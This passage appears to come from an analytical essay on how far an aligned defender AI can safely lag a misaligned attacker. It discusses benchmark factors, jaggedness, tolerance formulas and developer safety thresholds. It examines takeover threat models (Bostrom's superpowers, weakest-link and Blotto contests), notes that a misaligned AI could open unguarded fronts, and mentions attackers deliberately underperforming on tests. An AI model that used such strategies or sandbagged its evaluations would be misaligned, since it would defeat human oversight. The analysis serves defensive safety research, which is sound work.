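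How strongly scores in the two domains correlate is a separate matter, because it also depends on how much the tested models differ in general capability. If the standard deviation of general capability is $\sigma_g$ and that of the specific part is $\sigma_e$, and both domains depend equally on general capability ($a_d = 1$), the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

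The table shows this formula's results for models released evenly over periods of different lengths, assuming every model was at the frontier when it came out.

| Release period | Spread of general capability (standard deviation) | Correlation between two domains | Typical difference between the two lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 15.2 points | 0.90 | 8 months |
| 24 months | 8.7 points | 0.75 | 8 months |
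| 12 months | 4.3 points | 0.43 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2.2 points | 0.16 | 8 months |

The lags are equally uneven in every row. The correlation rises only because a longer period includes weaker models, which are worse at everything. Epoch AI explains some of the high correlations between benchmarks the same way, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, but some of them cover several years of models. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025.

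Mixing large and small models has a similar effect. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had from about 100 million to tens of billions of parameters, and larger models tended to have higher general ability, with a correlation of 0.54.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each model with others from the same time. Krakauer fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the largest component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer calls these results provisional because the sample is so small.

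When Zhu made a similar correction, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so there may be no real drop. Zhu also describes an earlier study in which correcting for model size instead of date lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

So general capability is more than a side effect of comparing old models with new ones. But these corrections probably aren't enough for comparing two leading systems. A company may release a large model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and correcting for release date doesn't remove the difference between them. Among the very best models, even the order may be unclear. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes models using three abilities and finds that the data don't support a decisive ranking of the leaders.

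### How much a single number misses

Zhu tested how well one index predicts results that weren't used to build it. These results came from four benchmarks of paid professional or multi-step work, such as GDPval, which uses tasks from real jobs. An average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on these benchmarks. Using three factors instead raised this to only 81%, and the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

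That is a good result for a single number, but the typical error was still 0.47 standard deviations. If one standard deviation among these models equals a year of frontier progress, the error is nearly six months, about as long as most of the lags researchers are trying to measure.

The 5-point spread in specific strengths is invented, and the real one may be smaller. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. At 15 points a year, that two-month difference is a specific advantage of only 2.5 points, so one number would have been good enough for most purposes.

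A single number is fairly safe for deciding which system is stronger when the overall lag is long compared with the differences between domains. With the 5-point spread, a follower four months behind overall would lead in about one domain in four, but a follower a year behind would lead in only about one in sixty.

A single number is much less safe for estimating the worst lag. If there were ten domains with independent specific strengths, the follower would on average be nearly nine months further behind in its worst domain than overall. A follower four months behind overall would typically be more than a year behind in its worst domain.

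### One ability or many habits?

Epoch's 2025 analysis offers two possible explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

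The second-largest component in Epoch's data is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all made by Anthropic, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and this work doesn't seem to have made its models equally good at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant compared with random data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention research that links their own second dimension to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested, which also fits the contingent explanation.

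If the contingent explanation is right, the correlation mostly reflects what developers choose to sell. A misaligned system that put all its effort into cyber operations, or an aligned system built only to defend networks, might not follow the pattern seen in commercial models. Lags measured on general-purpose products would then be a poor guide to such a system. If the deep explanation is right, a single number would be safer to use, because neither side could improve much in one domain without improving in the rest.

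Some apparent differences between models may come from the harness, the software that runs them. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the second component mainly reflects the harness. Its share rises, and the largest component's share falls, when the analysis includes the harnesses that developers build for their own models. A defender could therefore remove some weaknesses by changing the harness, without training a better model.

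Two other results are less informative here than they look. Krakauer removed the main component from five benchmarks and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, averaging -0.24. This average is weak evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that specialisation is hidden beneath general ability, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the average close to -0.25, even if the remaining differences are pure noise. The individual correlations are more interesting. After the removal, models that did unusually well on competition mathematics still tended to do well on graduate-level science, and those that did well on school arithmetic tended to do well on coding, although with 19 models this is only a hint.

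*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that one component explains 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cyber tasks. This may not show that a single lag is enough within cyber, because the analysis appears to treat the models as the variables and the tasks as the cases. If so, the 95% means that tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others. That could be true of two models that are three months apart on one task and a year apart on another.

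### Choosing the weights

An overall lag requires weights, and equal weights can mean two different things. One option is to calculate the lag in each domain and then average the lags. The other is to average the scores first and then calculate one lag from the result, as an index does. If the weight of domain *d* is $w_d$ and the leader improves steadily, the second method gives

$$L_{\text{index}} = \frac{\sum_d w_d v_d L_d}{\sum_d w_d v_d}$$

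When scores are averaged across domains before the lag is measured, each domain's lag is also weighted by its speed of progress, $v_d$. In the invented example, the lags are 4 months in cyber operations, 12 in persuasion and 6 in science. The leader gains 5 points a month in cyber and science but only 5 points a year in persuasion. The average of the three lags is 7.3 months, but the lag of the average score is 5.3 months. Persuasion, where the follower is furthest behind, has a third of the nominal weight but contributes only 4% of the leader's gain in points, so its lag has little effect on the index.

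Persuasion's influence on the overall lag also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a given change in opinion were worth twice as many points, that influence would nearly double. Averaging the domains' lags avoids this problem because they are all measured in months, but it requires a dated record of the leader's scores in each domain.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their index predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. More coding tests in the index would probably improve Claude's position, and more visual tests would probably improve Gemini's.

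In 2024, Zhang and Hardt compared multi-task benchmarks to elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They found that the more the tasks disagree, the more sensitive the overall ranking is to irrelevant changes. A ranking is therefore most stable when the tasks measure much the same thing, which is also when combining them loses the least information. For a defender that needs several very different abilities, an overall ranking would be less stable and less useful.

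### Profiles and the jaggedness index

The alternative to a single number is a profile, but someone still has to decide which abilities to include. Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate what tasks demand on 18 scales and use the results to build a profile of each model's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence by comparing an AI with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities taken from research on human cognition.

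These profiles could show why a model fails. For example, poor memory might explain why a model does badly at both long cyber tasks and long research tasks. But a profile built from abilities such as reasoning and memory doesn't directly show how far behind a system is at breaking into a network. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that without evidence that cognitive tests predict practical performance, it is hard to know what a strength or weakness on them means in the real world. They suggest two other kinds of profile, one based on practical skills such as coding and writing, and one based on what people use AI for. Profiles of practical skills seem the closest match to the domains a defender cares about.

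Their jaggedness index summarises how uneven a profile is. For each task *i*, it starts from $z_i$, the model's score relative to people in standard deviations. Any value beyond a limit, for example 3, counts as 3, which keeps extreme scores from dominating. The index is the standard deviation of the resulting values:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}$ is the average of the values. Morris and colleagues calculate the index for two Google models on two tasks.

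| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | -1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the visual puzzles than in mathematics. But the mathematics scores are relative to human experts. If they were relative to ordinary adults, both models would presumably be further ahead in mathematics and so look more jagged.

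The index shows how uneven a system is, but not where its weaknesses are. A system that is two standard deviations above people in cyber operations and one below them in persuasion has an index of 1.5. A system with those two scores swapped has the same index, but the two are very different for someone who has to protect a power grid from hackers.

Capping scores at 3 standard deviations causes another problem for very capable systems. An attacker that was four standard deviations above people in persuasion and ten above in cyber operations would score 3 in both, so its index would be zero and it would seem perfectly smooth. The index may work well for today's models, but it would fail for a superintelligence unless the cap were raised.

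A similar summary is possible for lags. The standard deviation of lags of 4, 12 and 6 months is 3.4 months. Reporting "7.3 months on average, with a spread of 3.4" would at least warn readers that the lag varies between domains. They would still need the full list to learn that the system is furthest behind in persuasion.

### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner and Ethan Mollick expect jaggedness to last, and Morris and colleagues think it probably will. They suggest that some training methods may make it worse, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This training improves easily scored abilities and may leave others behind. In a contingent world, developers would have to work on every weakness separately, and some might never be worth fixing.

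Morris and colleagues also present the opposite view, that jaggedness occurs during only one stage of AI development. A sufficiently advanced system might teach itself the skills it was relatively bad at.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Krakauer found that the main component explained 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group has only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has a strong general factor. METR's estimates suggest a stable gap in at least one case. AI's time horizon for operating a computer was far shorter than for software, but the two were growing at similar rates.

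Self-repair seems more plausible in some domains than in others. A system could practise programming millions of times and check its own results. It might need conversations with real people to improve at persuasion, and experiments that take weeks to improve at laboratory biology. An advanced attacker could therefore fix its weaknesses in programming quickly but keep its other weaknesses for much longer. This is speculation, since no existing system has repaired itself in this way.

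Even if the attacker became equally strong in every domain, the defender's lags could remain uneven, because they also depend on the defender's own strengths and weaknesses. Faster progress might make this unevenness harder to see when lag is measured in months. If the frontier moved at 150 index points a year instead of 15, a 5-point shortfall would add 12 days to the lag instead of four months, and the defender would seem almost equally far behind in every domain.

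## How should a tolerable lag be stated when abilities are uneven?

The simplest way to state a tolerable lag is as one number, *T*, such that the defender survives if its lag is below *T* months. This works when the defender is equally far behind in every domain. But when lag varies across domains, two defenders with the same average lag can have very different prospects.

Suppose defender A is 2 months behind the attacker in cyber, 2 in science and 11 in persuasion, while defender B is 5 months behind in all three. The table compares them under two invented sets of tolerances.

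| Domain | A's lag | B's lag | Tolerance, first case | Tolerance, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 2 months | 5 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Science | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Persuasion | 11 months | 5 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Average | 5 months | 5 months | | |

In the first case, A stays within every tolerance and B fails on cyber. In the second, B passes and A fails on persuasion. Both have an average lag of 5 months, so a rule based on the average gives them the same verdict whatever *T* is, and in each case it is wrong about one of them. Judging defenders by their longest lag doesn't work either, because B would always look safer than A, which is wrong in the first case.

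### How far one strength can replace another

An average lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another. If the limit is an average lag of 6 months across science, persuasion and cyber, a defender with no lag in the first two could be 18 months behind in cyber and still pass. If leads count as negative lags, a 12-month lead in science would allow a 30-month lag in cyber. Changing the weights changes the size of the offset but doesn't remove it.

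Strength in one domain can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A defender that is poor at persuading people may still convince them if its cyber skills let it show them records of what the attacker did. Better chemistry skills seem less likely to help during a network attack that lasts one night.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, expresses the amount of substitution as a single number, *p*. For *n* domain scores $s_i$, the overall score is

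$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives weak domains more influence on the result. The formula gives the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at -1, and as *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The overall score is 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and about zero at -1. It drops this sharply because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

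Part of that fall depends on an arbitrary choice. The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. Using 0.01 instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 40% without any change in its memory.

Fourati averages the results for *p* from -1 to 1 rather than choosing one value, which gives GPT-5 24%. That may be a fair compromise for describing general ability. But how far a defender's strengths can make up for its weaknesses depends on how the attack works, and the average could hide a weakness that lets the attacker win.

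The same idea works for lags. A longer lag is worse, so the exponent, here called *q*, has to rise from 1 instead of falling. If we divide each lag by the tolerance $T_d$ in its domain and count any lead as zero, the defender passes when

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{L_d}{T_d}\right)^{q}\right)^{1/q} \le 1$$

| | *q* = 1 (average) | *q* = 2 | Very large *q* (separate limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
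| A, tolerances of 4, 8 and 12 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| B, tolerances of 4, 8 and 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| A, tolerances of 6, 6 and 6 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.83 |
| B, tolerances of 6, 6 and 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Every system passes when we use the average. A lags by 11 months in persuasion, where the tolerance is 6 months, so it fails once *q* exceeds about 1.6. Under the first set of tolerances, B exceeds its cyber tolerance by less and fails only when *q* is above about 4.7. Even if we knew every tolerance exactly, some verdicts would still depend on how much substitution we allow.

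### The shape of the acceptable region

We can draw each defender as a point on a graph, with its cyber lag on one axis and its persuasion lag on the other. If we limit the weighted average of the two lags, the acceptable points are those below a sloping straight line. If we limit each lag separately, the acceptable region is a rectangle, or a box if we add science as a third axis. Under a joint boundary, the tolerable lag in one domain depends on the lag in another, so the region can have almost any shape.

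A joint boundary arises when an attack has several stages. Suppose the attacker must first trick an employee into giving up a password and then use it to take over a network. Suppose a defender stops 80% of intrusions if it is 2 months behind in cyber and 50% if it is 5 months behind. It catches 50% of the tricks if it is 5 months behind in persuasion and 10% if it is 11 months behind. A third defender, C, has B's lag in cyber and A's in persuasion. If the stages are independent, these invented rates give the results below.

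| Defender | Cyber lag | Persuasion lag | Attacker succeeds if it needs both stages | Attacker succeeds if either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 11 months | 18% | 92% |
| B | 5 months | 5 months | 25% | 75% |
| C | 5 months | 11 months | 45% | 95% |

If the attacker needs both stages and the highest acceptable chance of defeat is 30%, A and B pass and C fails. Separate limits on persuasion lag and cyber lag can't produce those results. A passes only if the persuasion limit is at least 11 months, and B passes only if the cyber limit is at least 5 months, but C would also pass under those limits.

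The last column is for the case where tricking people and breaking into networks are alternative routes to the same goal, so the defender has to block both. A goes from the safest of the three to much worse than B, although its lags haven't changed.

Sometimes a defender only needs to be good enough in one of two domains. Suppose any defender less than 4 months behind in either cyber or persuasion can stop the attack. Defenders with lags of 2 and 10 months, or 10 and 2, can stop it, but a defender with lags of 6 and 6 can't. No weighted average can reproduce this, because 6 and 6 is halfway between the two profiles that succeed.

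Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, usually combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge rather than depending on one narrow skill. This is some reason to expect attacks with several stages. But a capable attacker could have several such plans and need only one to work.

Joint boundaries are probably the most accurate, but they take far more evidence to draw. With four domains and five possible lags in each, separate limits require estimates for 20 cases, while a fully general joint boundary requires estimates for 625 combinations. A cautious compromise is to set separate limits tight enough that every profile within them is also acceptable under the joint boundary, though some adequate defenders will then fail. In the two-stage attack, for example, limits of 5 months in both domains would pass B and reject A, even though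 A performs better.

### What a month of lag is worth

All these tolerances are in months, so they have to shrink when progress speeds up, because the same lag then means a wider gap in ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, the "effective" scale of AI training grows 9-fold. If the rate of progress doubles, two such years of growth fit into one, and the scale grows 81-fold.

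A follower six months behind has a third of the leader's effective scale at the slower pace and a ninth at the faster pace. If the defender can tolerate at most a threefold disadvantage, its tolerable lag falls from six months at the slower pace to three at the faster.

Progress could speed up more than that. One danger sign in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that AI research, for several months, produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At five times the pace, a six-month tolerance would shrink to about five weeks.

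The tolerable lag also depends on how long the attack lasts. In a year-long persuasion campaign, a defender five months behind will gain the attacker's starting abilities with seven months left. The attacker may have improved by then, but the defender has time to learn and to ask people for help. If a network attack is over in one night, the defender has to rely on the abilities it already has.

A small difference in skill can also decide the outcome when the attacker gets many chances. Suppose a defender protects 1,000 independent systems, each attacked once, and loses if any one is breached. A defender that stops 99.9% of attacks has a 37% chance of protecting them all, while one that stops 99.5% has less than a 1% chance. A lag too small to notice on an ordinary benchmark could account for that difference. The same lag would matter much less if the defender could recover from individual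 breaches.

### Limits on level

Stating the limit in units of ability instead of time avoids the problem of changing pace. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes such a unit for the whole industry. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the unit is log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

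where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, those values correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, which still limits each model's absolute ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which comes closer to limiting a gap. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations, but it doesn't give a permissible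 gap, and it is unclear how to place people on a scale that measures token prediction.

Perplexity also shows that a lag in time can differ greatly from a gap in level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A follower could have been years behind with only a small gap in perplexity before the jump, and months behind with a large gap after it.

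But equal steps in level needn't have equal consequences either. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems after the company moved to a model at about 0.76. The step from 0.80 to 0.76 is half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. We can't be confident that a fixed gap in level is safe if we can't predict which skills will appear at a given level.

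Pachocki also acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A defender and an attacker with the same perplexity could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

### Limits on tasks

A third option is to name something the defender must be able to do against the attacker. The table compares hypothetical limits of each kind for cyber.

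| Unit | Example of a limit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | At most 4 months behind | Easy to use in planning | The gap in ability grows when progress speeds up |
| Level | At most 5 index points behind | Doesn't depend on the pace of progress | The same gap may be harmless at one level and decisive at another |
| Task | Remove the attacker from a test network within an hour in 95 of 100 trials | Closest to what the defence needs | The test may leave out the attack that actually happens |

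The task seems the best starting point because it is the only one of the three that directly describes a successful defence. Testers could then find the tolerable lag in months by repeating the trials with progressively older defenders. If models up to four months behind the attacker pass and older ones fail, the tolerable lag in that domain is four months today. Testers would have to repeat the trials when the pace of progress or the defender's tools changed.

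Testers would also need a safe stand-in for the attacker, such as the best available model. But a superintelligent attacker might use methods that no stand-in would find, so the tests would probably overstate the tolerable lag.

### The limits developers already use

AI companies already set limits by domain, mostly by naming tasks. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each. In cyber, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

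OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at this level. These definitions may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Two outside summaries, *CB Threat Models* and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, label these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, respectively.

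Named tasks are less precise than they look. ConductAtlas reports that the earlier version of CB-2 concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification, but a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a leading specialist, so it might cross the threshold under the earlier wording and not under the new one.

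OpenAI and Anthropic mostly set separate limits for each domain. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber, harmlessness in biology doesn't offset it. But some of the companies' rules depend on a combination of conditions. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked domain and can also act on its own for long periods. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI combines heavy reliance on the system, access to sensitive assets, and some capacity for independent action and deception.

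These frameworks limit what one model can do, not the gap between two systems, so their thresholds can give the wrong answer about whether a defender could contain an attacker. A defender of almost equal skill might contain an attacker that passes the Critical threshold in cyber, while a defender that is far behind might lose even to an attacker just below it.

Still, the limits are partly relative. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on how well protected real systems are, so a model that meets it today might not meet it in two years if defenders use AI to strengthen those systems. The High threshold in biology has a fixed baseline, since it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

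One commitment in Anthropic's policy depends on a gap between companies. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead", which the policy doesn't define in months, points or tasks. The clause is about how long the leader can wait, so it doesn't set a tolerable lag, which is how far behind the follower can safely be.

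### Being sure about every domain

Checking more domains creates more chances to be wrong. If testers are 90% confident that a defender is within its limit in each of four domains, and the errors are independent, their confidence that it is within all four is

$$0.9^4 = 0.656$$

or about 66%. With ten domains it would be 35%. To be 90% confident about all four together, testers would need about 97.4% confidence in each.

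Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same models, software and testers often produce the scores in several domains. Without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the joint confidence could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is near 90% if errors tend to occur together, but in that case, when the testers are wrong, they may be wrong in every domain at once. An attacker that deliberately underperformed on all its tests would cause this kind of error.

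Defender A shows how much this matters. With tolerances of 4, 8 and 12 months, it passed in all three domains. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of one month in cyber and science and two months in persuasion. If errors follow a bell curve and the measured lags are our best estimates, A is almost certainly within its science limit and has a 98% chance of being within its cyber limit. The chance is only 69% in persuasion, where its measured lag is one month inside the limit. If the errors are independent, A has about a 68% chance of being within all three limits.

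A safety margin can restore confidence, and its size should depend on how precisely testers can measure each domain. For 90% confidence in one domain, the measured lag has to be about 1.3 standard deviations of measurement error below the limit. For 97.4% confidence, the level needed in each of four domains, it has to be about 1.9 standard deviations below. At that level, if the standard deviation is two months, the measured lag in persuasion can be at most about 8 months to meet a 12-month limit.

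Developers have found it hard to choose such margins. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer and said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the precise buffer needed.

The burden of proof also matters. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed the model's level. A similar rule for the defender would treat it as too far behind in a domain until the evidence showed otherwise. For models that might hide their abilities, OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what they can do, which seems sensible for the attacker's side of the comparison.

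The tolerances are probably the largest source of error. Testers can measure the lag between two existing systems, though imperfectly, but a tolerance depends on a contest that hasn't happened, against an attacker that may not exist yet. A tolerance stated as 4 months could really be 2 or 8, and measuring the lag more precisely would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

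## Does a defender need to keep up only where an attack would be decisive?

A defender might need to keep up only in decisive domains, where an attacker's success would be sufficient or necessary for lasting control. For example, no plausible takeover depends on writing better poems than the defender can. Being ten years behind in poetry would therefore not make a defender more vulnerable, and the same may be true of most other things AI systems do.

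If a defender needs to keep up only where an attack would be decisive, defence becomes much easier. A defender a year behind overall might stay close to the attacker in two or three such domains if its developers concentrated on them, as Z.ai seems to have done in cyber with GLM-5.3, and the defender's overall lag would then hardly matter.

Neglecting pure mathematics is riskier than neglecting poetry, though both look harmless. Much of today's encryption relies on very large numbers being hard to factor. An attacker that found a fast way to factor them could read messages and forge signatures that the defender trusted. To tell whether a domain is safe to neglect, we have to ask what a lead in it would let the attacker do.

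### Bostrom's six superpowers

The classic list of abilities that matter for a takeover is Bostrom's six "cognitive superpowers". The first two columns below follow *Superintelligence 8*, from the same online reading group as *Superintelligence 7*. The last column is a rough judgement of what an attacker with only that superpower would still need.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | What the attacker would still need |
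|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | A way to act on the world |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Someone or something to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support and steering people's actions | A way to keep that support once people notice what is happening |
| Hacking | Escaping human control and stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Power over things that people can disconnect or run by hand |
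| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Factories and materials |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Protection from governments that can seize the money |

None of the six domains seems decisive alone. Social manipulation and technology research probably come closest, because a sufficiently persuasive attacker could get people to do everything else, and a sufficiently powerful weapon might need only a small factory. Hacking might be decisive if software ran most weapons and factories, so which domains are decisive can change even if the AI doesn't.

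Bostrom's superpowers are relative to other agents, so a superpower is a large gap in capability level, which a defender can remove by catching up. If the defender nearly matches the attacker at hacking, the attacker no longer has a hacking superpower, however skilled it is.

Participants in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion disagreed about which superpower mattered most. One thought intelligence amplification was much more important than the rest. Another replied that extreme social manipulation might also be enough, since the AI could get human researchers to improve it. This would require a lead in one domain to produce leads in others. A third worried that a system superhuman only at planning wars or trading shares might disrupt the world before anyone could stop it, if it worked inside a national military or a hedge fund.

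In that last case, the institution would supply the abilities the AI lacked. A very jagged system is arguably less likely to escape control than a smooth one because it depends on people to fill such gaps, as Morris and colleagues suggest. That is less reassuring if people have already given the system an army or a large budget.

### When one success is enough

If an attacker could gain control through any one of cyber operations, persuasion or biology, the defender has to defend against attacks in all three.

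Economists call the defender's problem a weakest-link problem and the attacker's a best-shot problem. Hirshleifer (1983) introduced the terms in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a paper about goods that a community shares. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each household maintains one stretch of a dike. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Chowdhury et al. (2016) apply the terms to terrorism, where a single successful attack serves the terrorists' purpose and defeats the intelligence agencies.

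Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more under the best-shot rule. This matters because the defender includes many institutions. Each country has a strong reason to do its part if any country's failure would doom the rest, but may wait for another to pay for a vaccine if one laboratory's vaccine would save everyone.

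*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a contest in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one. If there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff is zero even when it has an advantage on each of them, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the exact condition for the case where a side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the force there. If there are *n* fronts and winning is worth $v_D$ to the defender and $v_A$ to the attacker, the defender expects to gain nothing when

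$$v_D < (n-1)\,v_A$$

With four fronts, the defender must value winning more than three times as much as the attacker does before resistance is worth its cost.

Surrender makes sense in this model because the defender keeps whatever it doesn't spend. People facing extinction would have no use for the savings, so they would presumably commit everything. If both sides do that, and force works in the same way, each does best to spread its force evenly. The defender then holds every front with probability

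$$P = \left(\frac{D}{A+D}\right)^{n}$$

where *A* and *D* are the total forces of the attacker and defender.

| Number of fronts | Chance of holding them all with equal forces | Force needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 times the attacker's |
| 2 | 25% | 18 times |
| 4 | 6% | 37 times |
| 10 | 0.1% | 94 times |

These figures are bleak partly because luck has such a large effect on the outcome. If the larger force always won and the defender won ties, the defender could be certain of holding *n* fronts with *n* times the attacker's force, which is still far above parity. A defender that keeps up in every decisive domain may still lose if there are several such domains and winning any one of them is enough to take control.

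Kovenock and colleagues tested the theory on 96 students, who used tokens to attack or defend four targets. When the larger allocation always won, attackers struck at most one target, chosen arbitrarily, as the theory predicted. When luck played a part, the theory predicted that they would attack all four, but more than half the time they attacked at most one, and less than a quarter of the time they attacked all four. The researchers suggest that concentrating on one target feels natural when one success is enough, but an AI might not share that habit.

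### Colonel Blotto

In other contests, neither side needs to win everywhere. The classic model is the Colonel Blotto game, which Borel introduced in 1921 (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*). Two players each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible.

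Suppose each side has six units to divide among three battlefields. A division of 3-3-0 beats 2-2-2 on two of the three. But 4-1-1 beats 3-3-0, and 2-2-2 beats 4-1-1. Every division loses to some other, so an opponent can always beat a player whose choice is predictable, and good players randomise.

A side with less force does best to give up some battlefields. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) included a game in which the larger force on each battlefield always won it. Weaker players left some battlefields empty at random, while stronger players put some force on all of them.

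The weaker side may also try to widen the conflict. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, let players add battlefields before the fight. Only a player that was far enough behind in resources did so. A misaligned AI could be more capable than the defender and still have fewer computers, factories and people. It would then have a reason to open fronts that nobody was guarding.

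Battlefields can also differ in importance. In *Majoritarian Contests with Asymmetric Battlefields* (2013), a player wins by taking one large battlefield and any small one, or by taking all the small ones. A defender could therefore lose the most important domain and still survive by holding all the others. "Decisive" is then a matter of degree, and the large battlefield deserves more of the defender's effort, but not all of it.

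### Plans that need several abilities

The defender's position improves if each plan needs several abilities together, because stopping one step stops the plan. Suppose the attacker has two plans. Plan 1 needs cyber operations, which would succeed with probability 0.8, and planning, which would succeed with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, the plan works with probability

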